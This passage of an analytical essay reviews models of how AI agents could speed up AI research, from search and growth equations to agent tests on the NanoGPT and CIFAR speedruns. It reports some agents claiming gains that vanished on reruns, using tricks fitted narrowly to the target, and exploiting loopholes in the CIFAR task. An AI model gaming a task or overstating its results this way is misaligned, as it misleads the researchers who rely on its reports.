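At the old rate, each unit of human spending again removes the same fraction of what is left. On a graph of the logarithm of the share left, the lines for human search before and after the agent are therefore parallel. Someone counting improvements would still see a fall. The agent in the example leaves 44% of the pool, so people now find improvements at 44% of the rate they would in a fresh pool. Without the agent, they would also have slowed to that rate, but only after spending 0.81 units.

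While the agent spends its 0.26, it achieves as much as 0.81 of human spending, so the search looks 3.1 times as fast. In the apple-picking model, a total budget of 3 achieves as much as 3.55 of human spending. A forecaster who expected the 3.1-fold speedup to last would predict 9.3.

A jump can also fade for reasons other than limited reach, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues describe "growth spurts" with such causes. Under Amdahl's law, for example, a program becomes at most twice as fast if AI can speed up only half of it. Being close to a natural limit has the same effect, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. To tell these cases from limited reach, a laboratory would need to see where the remaining time goes.

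The harder problem is that new agents keep arriving. Suppose each generation halves the share of the pool that agents can't reach, from 40% to 20% to 10%, while the finding rate stays the same. After the first agent, the best amount to spend on each new one is about 0.24, for work that would cost about 0.69 if people did it. If people spend 1 between releases, progress per dollar averages 1.4 times the human rate. If they spend only 0.25, it averages 1.9 times, and the steps are so close together that the record looks like a steady line with a steeper slope. Cunningham and Shetty expect real progress to look smooth for this reason, and also because human discoveries create new openings for agents, which the model ignores, and because AI helps people with their own work.

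This weakens the model's most distinctive prediction, but the explanation of the smooth line still matters, because in the apple-picking model the steeper slope depends on a supply of better agents. A laboratory could test for limited reach by running the same agent on one problem for months. If its progress fades while newer agents still find improvements in the same program, that is good evidence that its reach is limited.

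Public records don't yet show whether AI agents bring a one-time gain or a lasting acceleration. METR's *Q* (2026) looked for changes in the pace of several kinds of discovery up to August 2026. Reports of security flaws had risen steeply. For cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, they went from nine in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. Seven series of optimisation records, including chess programs and data compression, showed no clear change, which METR finds puzzling given how many individual records AI has set. Companies may be keeping their best finds secret. The rise in reported security flaws could be a large one-time gain or the start of a faster pace. If agents are clearing a stock of old flaws faster than programmers add new ones, the count should fall back. The flat optimisation series are evidence against a large, lasting acceleration in public work on those problems,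 but a small one-time gain could easily go unnoticed in them.

### What the apple-picking model leaves out

People and agents search separately in the model, but in most laboratories they work together. METR expects a mixed team to outperform either people or agents alone if people use the agent well, though it also points to evidence that people sometimes do worse with AI help than without it. A full model would include an agent that finds some improvements alone and also raises q_H. The search for improvements that the agent can't find alone would then be permanently faster.

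Even when the agent and the people don't work together, it is hard to divide the credit between them. If the team spends 0.26 on the agent and 1 on people, they find 84% of the pool. The agent alone would have found 56% and the people alone 63%. These shares add up to 119% rather than 84% because each would have found some of what the other did. So if a company says that AI produced a certain share of its improvements, we can't tell from that share how much slower the company would have been without AI.

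The model also assumes that people can't choose where to search. Once an agent has cleared the low branches, people might stop looking there. If they then searched only the other 40% of the tree and found each remaining improvement 2.5 times as fast, a single generation of agents would permanently raise the pace of human progress. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that people can direct their attention, and say it isn't clear whether this would change the results much. It would in this simple case, so it is worth modelling.

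The model's only input is thinking, but researchers also need computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got conflicting answers about how much this need limits AI research. At a minimum, the price of a search should include the cost of its experiments, which can change q_A and q_H by different amounts.

Finally, there may be no sharp limit at k. Suppose the agent can find every improvement, but its finding rates vary from one improvement to the next, following a gamma distribution with a = 1 and an average of 10. The share left after it spends x is then 1/(1 + 10x). People who find every improvement at a rate of 1 still overtake this agent, at a spend of about 3.6. An expenditure horizon therefore shows that the agent's returns fall faster than people's, but not that there are improvements it can't find. If the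 price of running the agent fell a thousandfold, the agent with varied finding rates would find almost the whole pool for a spend of 1, while an agent with a k of 0.6 would still stop at 60%.

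## Letting improvements speed up the search

In every version so far, the searchers' abilities stayed the same unless a new agent arrived from outside. But the team's program trains language models, and a better language model might make a better agent. The agent's abilities would then depend on what the search has already found.

### Agents that gain reach

Cunningham and Shetty add this feedback to their apple-picking model by letting the robot eat the apples and grow taller. Each time step is one generation of AI models. Each generation of agents finds everything within its reach, and the total found so far determines the reach of the next generation. They measure reach as a height, from 0 at the ground to 1 at the top of the tree, because some heights may hold more improvements than others.

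Let f be the density of improvements just out of reach, and b the height that agents gain for each unit of the pool found. If one generation reaches 0.1 higher than the last, it finds an extra 0.1 × f of the pool, so the next generation reaches another 0.1 × b × f higher. Each increase in height is therefore b × f times the previous one.

Suppose agents reach 0.2 and the next generation reaches 0.3. The last column is for a tree where improvements are dense in the lower half (b·f = 1.5) and sparse in the upper half (b·f = 0.4).

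| Generation | b·f = 0.75 | b·f = 1.5 | Dense below, sparse above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.47 | top of the tree | 0.82 |
| Eventually | 0.60 | top of the tree | 0.92 |

With b·f at 0.75, the steps shrink toward zero and add up to 0.1/(1 − 0.75), or 0.4. With b·f at 1.5, the steps grow until the pool is empty. In the last column, the first three generations match the runaway case, so anyone who measured b·f then would wrongly expect agents to reach the top.

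Feedback matters even when b·f is below 1. If b·f is 0.75, a discovery by human researchers that initially raises the agents' reach by 0.01 eventually raises it by a total of 0.04. But human researchers also make some of the discoveries that the agents would otherwise have made. If people have already found half of the improvements just above the agents' reach, extending that reach yields only half as many new ones, which halves b·f.

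Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept. It measures time in generations rather than months, so it gives no dates. Nobody has measured b or f.

### The standard growth equation

Most published models replace the tree with an equation that Charles Jones, who also wrote the recipe model, introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β).

Here A is efficiency, R is the research input at that moment and δ is a constant that sets the units. The duplication exponent is λ, and β measures diminishing returns, or how much harder progress gets as efficiency rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × R^λ × A^(−β).

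To get the returns to research, r, suppose that human research input and efficiency both grow at steady rates. For efficiency's growth rate to stay constant, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of R multiplies R^λ by 2^λ, which offsets λ/β doublings of A, so r = λ/β.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the AI becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6, that factor is about 0.93 if β = 0.5, so progress accelerates, and about 1.11 if β = 0.75, so progress slows. The doubling time stays constant when λ = β, or r = 1.

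If the first doubling takes three months, the total time in months is as follows.

| Doublings of efficiency | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| 10 | 22 | 30 | 50 |
| 20 | 34 | 60 | 192 |
| 40 | 42 | 120 | 1,725 |

The columns differ little over the first five doublings, but the time to reach the fortieth doubling ranges from three and a half years to more than 140. In the first column, every doubling happens within 45 months, when the equation makes efficiency infinite.

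Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the dividing line with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The first researcher needs two papers to double efficiency, after which the same computers can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the next two take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed.

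Progress can be fast even while it is slowing. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. AI software would then be about 30 times as good after ten months.

### What β stands for

A pool that empties and a β above zero both make progress harder, and one can be converted into the other. In the basic model with equal finding rates, progress per unit of effort is proportional to G, the gain left in the pool, measured in logarithms. A 1% rise in efficiency lowers G by 0.01, which slows progress by 1/G percent, so β at that moment is 1/G.

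The earlier pool of 100 improvements of 5% each holds a total gain of 4.88. β is about 0.2 at the start and about 0.4 when half the pool is gone, and it keeps rising as the pool empties. If research input rises in step with efficiency and λ is 1, progress accelerates until G falls to 1. Efficiency is then about 48 times its starting level, and growth is ten times as fast as at the start. After that, growth slows, and it stops when efficiency reaches its ceiling of 131 times the starting level.

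Someone who measured β early in this search and assumed it would stay at 0.2 would calculate an r of about 5 and predict endless acceleration. If finding rates follow a gamma distribution of shape a, β is instead (1 + 1/a)/G. For a = 1 this is 2/G, so progress starts to slow when efficiency is only 18 times its starting value.

The equation also treats all research effort as the same. In the apple-picking model, it fits human search if late finds are worth more than early ones, but it doesn't fit search by an agent with limited reach, because that agent stops making progress once it has found everything it can reach. A value of β fitted to data on human research would therefore overstate what such an agent could do by itself.

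### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's simulation, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), starts when AI can do all AI research. In it, a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The number of chips stays fixed, so all further progress comes from software.

The first input is the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden drew on several sources, including a survey of five AI researchers. The researchers' answers imply roughly 10 times faster software progress when they were asked about the speed-up as a whole, and 28 times when they were asked about its separate causes. In a simple calculation, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress only 2.8 times, because their work overlaps and they share a fixed number of chips. Having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up another 5.5 times, for a total of about 15. Davidson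 and Houlden chose a lower estimate, with a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements.

They began with an estimate of 1.4 for r, based on image recognition. They doubled it because efficiency gains can also be used to make models more capable, and raised it to 4 to include improvements made after a model's main training. Then they cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen over time. These adjustments are large enough that the final figure depends heavily on judgement. Their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6.

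The ceiling involved the most guesswork. Training an AI system that can automate research might take 10,000 times as much computing as a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime. Human learning is far from perfect, because people live too briefly to see much data, spend little of their time on relevant material and have physically constrained brains. Adding up such factors, Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the starting point.

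In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. Random search in a fixed pool produces the same linear decline, because β is inversely proportional to the remaining gain. But with the ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away and the simulation's median values for the other inputs, r would start at about 7.6 if all improvements had the same finding rate. An r of 1.2 corresponds to a pool in which finding rates vary widely, following a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of about 0.2.

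Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs. AI made at least three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, within one year in about 60% of runs, and at least ten years' worth in about 20%. About half of recent progress has come from more computing, so three years of total progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

Most of this speed comes from the initial jump. With every input at its median, r falls below 1 when progress is a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and by then feedback has raised the pace by less than a third. Feedback matters much more in runs with a high r and a distant ceiling. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually before it can do all of it. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year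 rose to 32%, at least partly because they also assumed a higher r and a more distant ceiling. They describe the whole exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### Feedback before full automation

Today's AI systems do only part of the research, so doubling their efficiency doesn't double research input. Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback loop into three links: how much efficiency rises with research, how much AI capabilities rise with efficiency, and how much research effort rises with AI capabilities. Each link is a ratio of percentage changes. Their product has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate with no growth in computing or human staff.

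They estimate that this would require research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been about 9%, which makes the loop roughly 60% as strong as it needs to be. There are signs that the loop has been getting stronger. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) calls the estimates very loose and says that the most uncertain link is the extent to which better models speed up the search for better algorithms.

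A loop at 60% strength still matters when staff and computing are growing. If its strength stayed constant, efficiency would eventually grow 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as fast as without the loop. Better AI can also bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic feedback could carry progress past the threshold even if software alone would not.

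*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli (October 2026), argues that a single r hides two requirements. He defines efficiency as the research output from each unit of computing on tasks that AI can already do, and capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In his model A is a general level of AI technology that raises both. With computing and human staff fixed, a software intelligence explosion requires

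r_E = λη/β > 1 and r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1.

When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The remaining parameter, σ, is between 0 and 1 and measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. If η is 1, the first condition is the familiar λ/β > 1.

The first condition rules out cases in which a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. The second rules out the slowdown described earlier, in which human tasks become the bottleneck. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates.

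Tadepalli estimates r_E at 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year in logarithms, by that of research staff, 0.86. For r_C he uses the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Under his assumptions, each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. He counts only the growth in task length that comes from better software, and gets an r_C of 3.45.

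Both estimates are above 1, but their 95% ranges run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times. An explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. In 37% only the capability condition held, in 7% only the efficiency condition held, and in the remaining 7% neither did.

He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. We should expect a figure near one half when the central estimate of the weaker condition is almost exactly at the threshold. His finding that efficiency is the weaker condition is more robust, since efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of draws. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an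 explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Even past the threshold, growth also speeds up very slowly if r is only slightly above 1. In the long run, each 1% rise in cumulative research raises the growth rate by r − 1 percent, where r is the lower of the two returns. With an r of 1.07, cumulative research would have to grow about 20,000-fold before the growth rate doubled. That would count as an explosion in Tadepalli's model, but it would look like steady growth for a long time.

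His model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, a constraint that could make an explosion less likely. It also treats better-than-human research taste as just another efficiency gain, so it could miss an explosion caused by AI systems choosing much better research directions than any person would.

### Whether growth could become infinite

When r is above 1, the standard equation makes efficiency infinite on a definite date. Ord (August 2026) points out that this depends on the exact form of the equation. If dA/dt = f(A), where f now stands for any function of efficiency, each small rise dA takes time dA/f(A), so the total time for A to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A). Efficiency becomes infinite in finite time only if that integral is finite.

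If A increases at a rate proportional to A^1.01, or to A raised to any other power above 1, it becomes infinite in a finite time. If the rate is proportional to A × log(A), growth still outruns every exponential, but A remains finite on every date. The two kinds of equation can be almost impossible to tell apart in practice. When A is a million, a small percentage change in A changes A × log(A) by about the same percentage as it changes A^1.07.

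Ord's second objection is that the equation lets each improvement help with the next one immediately, whereas a real AI system has to be designed and trained before it can do any research. Ord calls the time it takes one generation of AI to produce the next the *generation time*. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any period, and each makes only a finite improvement. Even if every generation squared the efficiency of the last, taking it from 10 to 100 to 10,000, efficiency would never become infinite.

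A model can reach infinity in finite time only if its generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. In Solomonoff's 1985 model, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then work twice as fast and double it again in one year, then in six months, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If generation times shrink like this, even a fixed gain from each generation would be enough.

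In Eth and Davidson's example, successive doublings of efficiency take 2, 1.5, 1.1 months and so on, and the equation makes efficiency infinite after eight months. If each generation instead doubles efficiency but takes at least a month, then after eight months efficiency has risen 64-fold and is doubling every month.

Eth and Davidson had suggested that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could make training three times as fast and still leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. When Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their simulation, the chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. That is a good answer to the worry that training would prevent fast progress, but it doesn't answer Ord's point about infinity, because training can't become arbitrarily short.

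Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite efficiency. He thinks the growth rate might climb as AI takes over research, settle at a much higher level when generation times can't fall any further, and then drop as AI approaches a ceiling. This could still be dangerous, because even a constant tenfold speedup in research would produce ten years of progress in one.

The objection is a bigger problem for attempts to recognise an explosion from data. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on f(A) at every future level of A, so measurements over a limited range can't show whether it will. Ord treats a measured acceleration as some evidence for an explosion, and would also look at how the strength of the feedback is changing and how far generation times could fall. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

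### Eight parameters or 33

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa, reduces the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model to eight. Kwa keeps the standard growth equation and the idea that AI takes over research gradually as *effective compute*, which is computing multiplied by efficiency, increases. If AI can do a share f of the tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and their labour counts 1/(1 − f) times as much. The equation becomes

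dA/dt = (L/(1 − f))^λ × C^ζ × A^(1−β),

where L is human labour, C is computing and ζ measures the direct benefit of more computing. The share f follows an S-shaped curve. Moving it from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, depending on how fast automation is assumed to go.

| | Kwa's model | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of AI progress | effective compute | length of tasks AI can complete |
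| Automation | approaches 100% but never reaches it | AI eventually does all coding |
| Tasks AI can do | never a bottleneck | at first only somewhat faster than people |
| More computing with the same labour | progress can rise without limit | progress levels off |
| Research taste | not separate from other skills | separate, and can surpass people's |

The AI Futures Model has two phases. In the first, AI takes over coding. In the second, AI systems with better research taste than people speed up progress further, until they approach physical limits. Kwa's model covers only the first phase.

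His median date for 99% automation is late 2032. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high in most runs, and efficiency has risen at least a thousandfold. He takes this as a sign that the larger model's conclusions are fairly robust, since they still hold without superhuman taste or full automation.

Kwa gets these results without a software intelligence explosion. In his model, a 1% rise in efficiency can raise the effective amount of human labour by at most 0.67%, and λ is at most 0.35. Multiplying these gives 0.23, which is below even his lowest value for β, 0.3, so progress would slow down in every run if computing and staff were fixed. Progress stays fast in his forecast because he assumes that computing grows 2.6-fold and staff twofold each year until 2029, and both more slowly after that. The forecast doesn't support the claim that software alone could produce runaway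 progress, but it does suggest that progress could be very fast without a software intelligence explosion.

The date of automation depends most on β and on how quickly growth in effective compute leads to automation. It would fall after 2036 only if β were high and effective compute led to automation slowly. Kwa would like to test the model on the years before 2026 but thinks this probably isn't feasible, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

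## Checking a model against the record of one optimisation problem

A search model is easier to test against a single program than against AI research as a whole, if people have logged every improvement to the program. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, has such a log. Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on eight Nvidia H100 chips until it reaches a fixed score at predicting text it has not seen. They may change the model's design, the training method and the code. Each record builds on the last, so improvements add up as in the accumulating version of the search model.

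We can check a model against this log by listing the accepted improvements in order, with the gain from each in logarithms and the work it took. We should also look for failed attempts, because we can't tell from the successes alone how much searching went on between them. If the pool of possible improvements is small and fixed, the work needed for a 1% gain should rise as the pool empties. If people find the large improvements first, the gains should shrink. If an agent has limited reach, a second run that starts where the first one finished should add much less.

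### Where the gains came from

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. In April, METR used an AI coding assistant to help classify the records. Ideas that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, ideas they adapted made it 3.0 times as fast, and ideas they invented made it 1.6 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, the invented ideas supplied only about 14% of the total gain. Changes that METR rated shallow or moderate, such as switching to a newly released library, produced a 21-fold speed-up, or nearly 90% of the gain on the same scale.

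Some of the deep ideas came early and others came late. The third record came from Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's weights, which cut training time by 21%. Much larger models such as Kimi K2 are now trained with it. Record 58 came from a new way for the model to compare words in a text. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

The gains shrank once and then stopped shrinking. The first 19 or so records made training about 14 times as fast, or roughly 15% faster per record. The next 60 or so, up to April 2026, made it 2.3 times as fast, or about 1.3% per record, with no trend in size. This looks like a search that used up one stock of ready-made ideas and then moved on to another. The rules also partly explain why the gains stopped shrinking. An improvement has to stand out from the random variation between runs to count as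 a record, so the recorded gains can't shrink below what people can measure.

In speedrunning, players compete to finish a video game in the shortest time. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) found that, across 25 categories of speedrunning, improvements shrank as a power of the number of earlier records. If the exponent were one, the 82nd record would improve on the one before by about a quarter as much as the 19th did. NanoGPT shows no such decline between its 19th and 82nd records. One likely reason is that a game rarely changes, while NanoGPT contestants can use techniques that other researchers have just developed.

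Erdil and Sevilla hoped to use the same law to forecast machine-learning benchmarks. They had too few records to confirm that it held there, although it predicted better than assuming no further improvement. If it does hold, about one improvement in fifty should be more than ten times as large as recent ones. In that case, a modeller can't rule out a big gain even after seeing 60 small ones in a row.

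Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four shallow or moderate, and none was an invention. One agent did notice that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show that agents can't reach the deeper ideas. If agents invented things as often as the later contestants did, there would still be about a 20% chance of seeing no inventions in four records.

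### What each gain cost

The log gives the size of each gain but not the hours spent on it. In July, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had taken them about 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours for every record from the code and the discussion around it. On the six records with known hours, the model's total was 37% too low, so METR scaled its estimates up. The scaled estimates came to about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,500 at $150 an hour.

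Costs were far lower at the start. METR estimates that each 1% gain cost about $200 over the first $50,000 of labour and about $2,500 over the next $200,000. The early contestants were mostly importing techniques that other people had spent years developing. A single curve fitted to the whole record would show steeply diminishing returns, but it would leave out those years. Imported changes took about two hours per 1% gain, while invented ones took roughly eight times as long.

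In the later period, as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, the effort needed for a 1% gain did not visibly rise. This means that β was close to zero in the standard growth equation. METR found this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

The hours are rough guesses. For one record, the contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experiments, but the AI judge estimated seven from the small change to the code. The estimate also leaves out about 500 hours that one of the two contributors spent over a year thinking and chatting about ideas. METR's total for the whole contest, with 38 contributors, is only 1,650 hours. These omissions probably make $2,500 too low, and they would hide a rise in costs if the uncounted work grew over time.

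### What a flat cost says about the pool

Taken at face value, the flat cost is evidence against the law of logarithmic returns. Under that law, the cost of another 1% gain is proportional to the total spent so far. Total spending on the contest grew from $50,000 to $250,000 during the later period, so the cost of a 1% gain should have risen fivefold.

If the effort needed for a given amount of progress stays flat, the pool of possible improvements may be so large that contestants have barely touched it. The pool may also be refilling as they search, because each find opens up another or because outside researchers keep adding techniques. A long chain of improvements, each available only after the last, would look the same until it ended. So would a fixed pool in which later finds are worth more. The record of effort alone can't separate these explanations, though they make very different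 predictions about what happens next.

If the pool is fixed, we can work out the least it must still contain. Suppose that when the program took three minutes, its speed could still double D times. With equal finding rates, progress per hour of work is proportional to the gain left in the pool. After one doubling, D − 1 doublings remain, so the pace is (D − 1)/D of what it was. If the pace fell by less than 20%, then (D − 1)/D is more than 0.8 and D is more than 5. More than four doublings then remain at 1.5 minutes, so the program could still become more than 16 times as fast and train in under six seconds.

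The table repeats the calculation for other limits on the fall in pace. In the last column, finding rates follow a gamma distribution with a = 1, so the pace is proportional to the square of the remaining gain.

| Pace fell by less than | Speed-up left, equal rates | Speed-up left, spread rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | at least 512-fold | at least 370,000-fold |
| 20% | at least 16-fold | at least 355-fold |
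| 33% | at least 4-fold | at least 22-fold |
| 50% | at least 2-fold | at least 5-fold |

The answer depends a lot on how large a fall the data can rule out, and they probably can't rule out a 20% fall. The AI judge's estimates averaged 13 hours per record, give or take eight. With that much scatter, chance alone would typically make the averages for the earlier and later halves of the period differ by about 15%. A gradual 20% fall in pace would raise the later average by only about 12%.

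The contributors may also have become better at searching. Both said that experience had not reduced the time they needed to find an improvement, because their tools and intuitions got better while good ideas became scarcer. Suppose they became 50% more productive as training time halved. If the time needed to find an improvement stayed the same, the gain left in the pool must have shrunk by a third, which leaves only a fourfold speed-up with equal rates. The lower half of the table is therefore a safer guide than the 16-fold figure.

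### Counting the failures

Both contributors told METR that most of their time went into ideas that didn't work. One tried about 30 ideas over three days and found a single good one, which made training 3.1% faster. The contest's log contains nothing about the others.

Karpathy's automated search, which he calls autoresearch, is more informative in this respect, because we know that its 20 finds came from about 700 attempts, each a training run of about five minutes on one chip. Cunningham and Shetty report Karpathy as saying that he had missed these improvements when tuning the program by hand, but that they were not groundbreaking research. They included new values for the settings of the optimiser (the rule that updates the model's weights). Some were even changes to the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of a run, and a lucky seed can improve a score without improving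 the method.

The count alone didn't show whether the agent had found most of the pool or almost none of it. The timing of the finds would help. If the pool held 25 improvements, all equally likely to be found, the agent should have made about 14 of its 20 finds in the first 350 attempts and six in the rest. If the pool held 2,000, the split should be almost exactly ten and ten. But a pool of 2,000 would still produce 14 or more of the 20 finds in the first half about 6% of the time. One run of this length can suggest that a pool is running out, but it can't confirm it.

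### METR's agent runs

To measure expenditure horizons, METR ran six models on the speedrun, starting from record 78, which trains in 85.56 seconds. Each model had 32 H100 chips and a budget of up to $10,000 over five days for its own running costs and experiments. In most runs, 70–90% of the money went on experiments, and METR thinks a better setup would cost much less. METR then did at least 40 reruns of every version claimed as progress.

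GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their reported gains vanished in the reruns. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. At $2,500 per 1%, people would have gained about 4% for $10,000.

False gains are hard to avoid when an agent tests many variants and keeps the best score. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. If none of them had any effect, and random error in each score had a standard deviation of 0.3%, the best would still look about 0.9% faster. So anyone who fits a search model to an agent's own log of best scores will find progress even if there was none.

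The contest's maintainer then reviewed the changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. He would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected tricks that depended too closely on the exact target, such as freezing part of the network just before the model reached that target. His favourite change was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data-loading code, which it came up with after studying how long each training step took. He described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs", useful here but unlikely to help with other models.

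The horizons also depend heavily on what a human gain costs.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human work were 2.5 times cheaper, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall by a factor of 27 and GPT-5.5 would be slightly ahead. METR argues that the measure is still useful for comparing models because the ranking stays roughly the same. That is fair for large differences, such as the one between Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.1. But a dollar figure for the horizon is hard to interpret without the human cost used to calculate it, which here comes from two interviews and an AI judge.

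The newer models gained roughly the same amount from each doubling of spending, well into the thousands of dollars. An agent whose reach ends sharply at k should level off faster than that. Steady gains per doubling better fit an agent that can find most things but finds some extremely slowly. METR nevertheless sees the overall pattern, a steep start followed by a long, nearly flat stretch, as the one the apple-picking model predicts. Because there was only one run per model, either description is defensible.

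The choice of starting point also matters. METR first started agents from record 12, set in November 2024, but some of the models showed knowledge of later records. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known improvements from the speedrun. METR left those runs out of its results. None of the models showed knowledge of records after 78, but by then the program already included work by other agents, which may have used some of the improvements that the models could otherwise have found.

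### Longer runs and newer models

Another track of the contest counts training steps instead of seconds, and contestants mainly change the optimiser and its settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two agents that made about 10,000 training runs on this track in two weeks. They set new records in every session, which is some evidence against a sudden limit to what they could find. But the total gain was small, from a human baseline of 2,990 steps to a best result of 2,930.

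Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, covers 153 runs by 18 models without internet access. The agents started from a version that needed 3,290 steps, compared with a claimed 2,600 for the best human entry. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap, and made half of that progress on the first day. GPT-5.5's best run closed 8%.

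Fable 5's result is hard to compare with those in METR's test, though it looks far better. Prime Intellect's agents began with a program that still lacked many known improvements. Cunningham and Shetty's model predicts that an agent will progress rapidly from such a starting point and then stop short of the best human result. METR's agents began near the best human result, and all were older than Fable 5. Prime Intellect also gave most models at least three attempts and continued only the most promising one. It cites another test, by the company Intology, in which agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress in under three days.

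None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and almost every model found the same winning ideas. This overlap suggests that combining what several agents found would add much less than the sum of their separate gains. A direct test would be to restart an agent from its own final program and compare the gain per dollar with that of its first run. The test would need many repetitions, because two runs of the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after a day, nearly a fifth of Fable 5's gain in that time.

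The successful agents' work also revealed a problem with the basic model, which gives each improvement a fixed value. Kimi K3 deleted two changes that had helped it set an earlier record, because a later change had made them useless. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 looked for pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. Adding up the gains as they were first measured would miss both effects. One can check for them by removing each improvement from the final program and measuring how much speed is lost.

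Image recognition has a similar contest, in which entrants train a program to 94% accuracy on a set of small pictures called CIFAR-10. The post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test of Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on this task. Fable 5 produced the best result so far, but it also exploited loopholes in the task.

In all these tests the agents worked alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a training script with help from either Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared a newer model with an older one, so it doesn't measure the benefit of AI over unaided work. But it suggests that testing agents alone can miss a large part of what a better model contributes.

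### One large improvement instead of many small ones

A speedrun rewards small changes, and a search for one substantial new method may go quite differently. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recent human-designed method that neither agent had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

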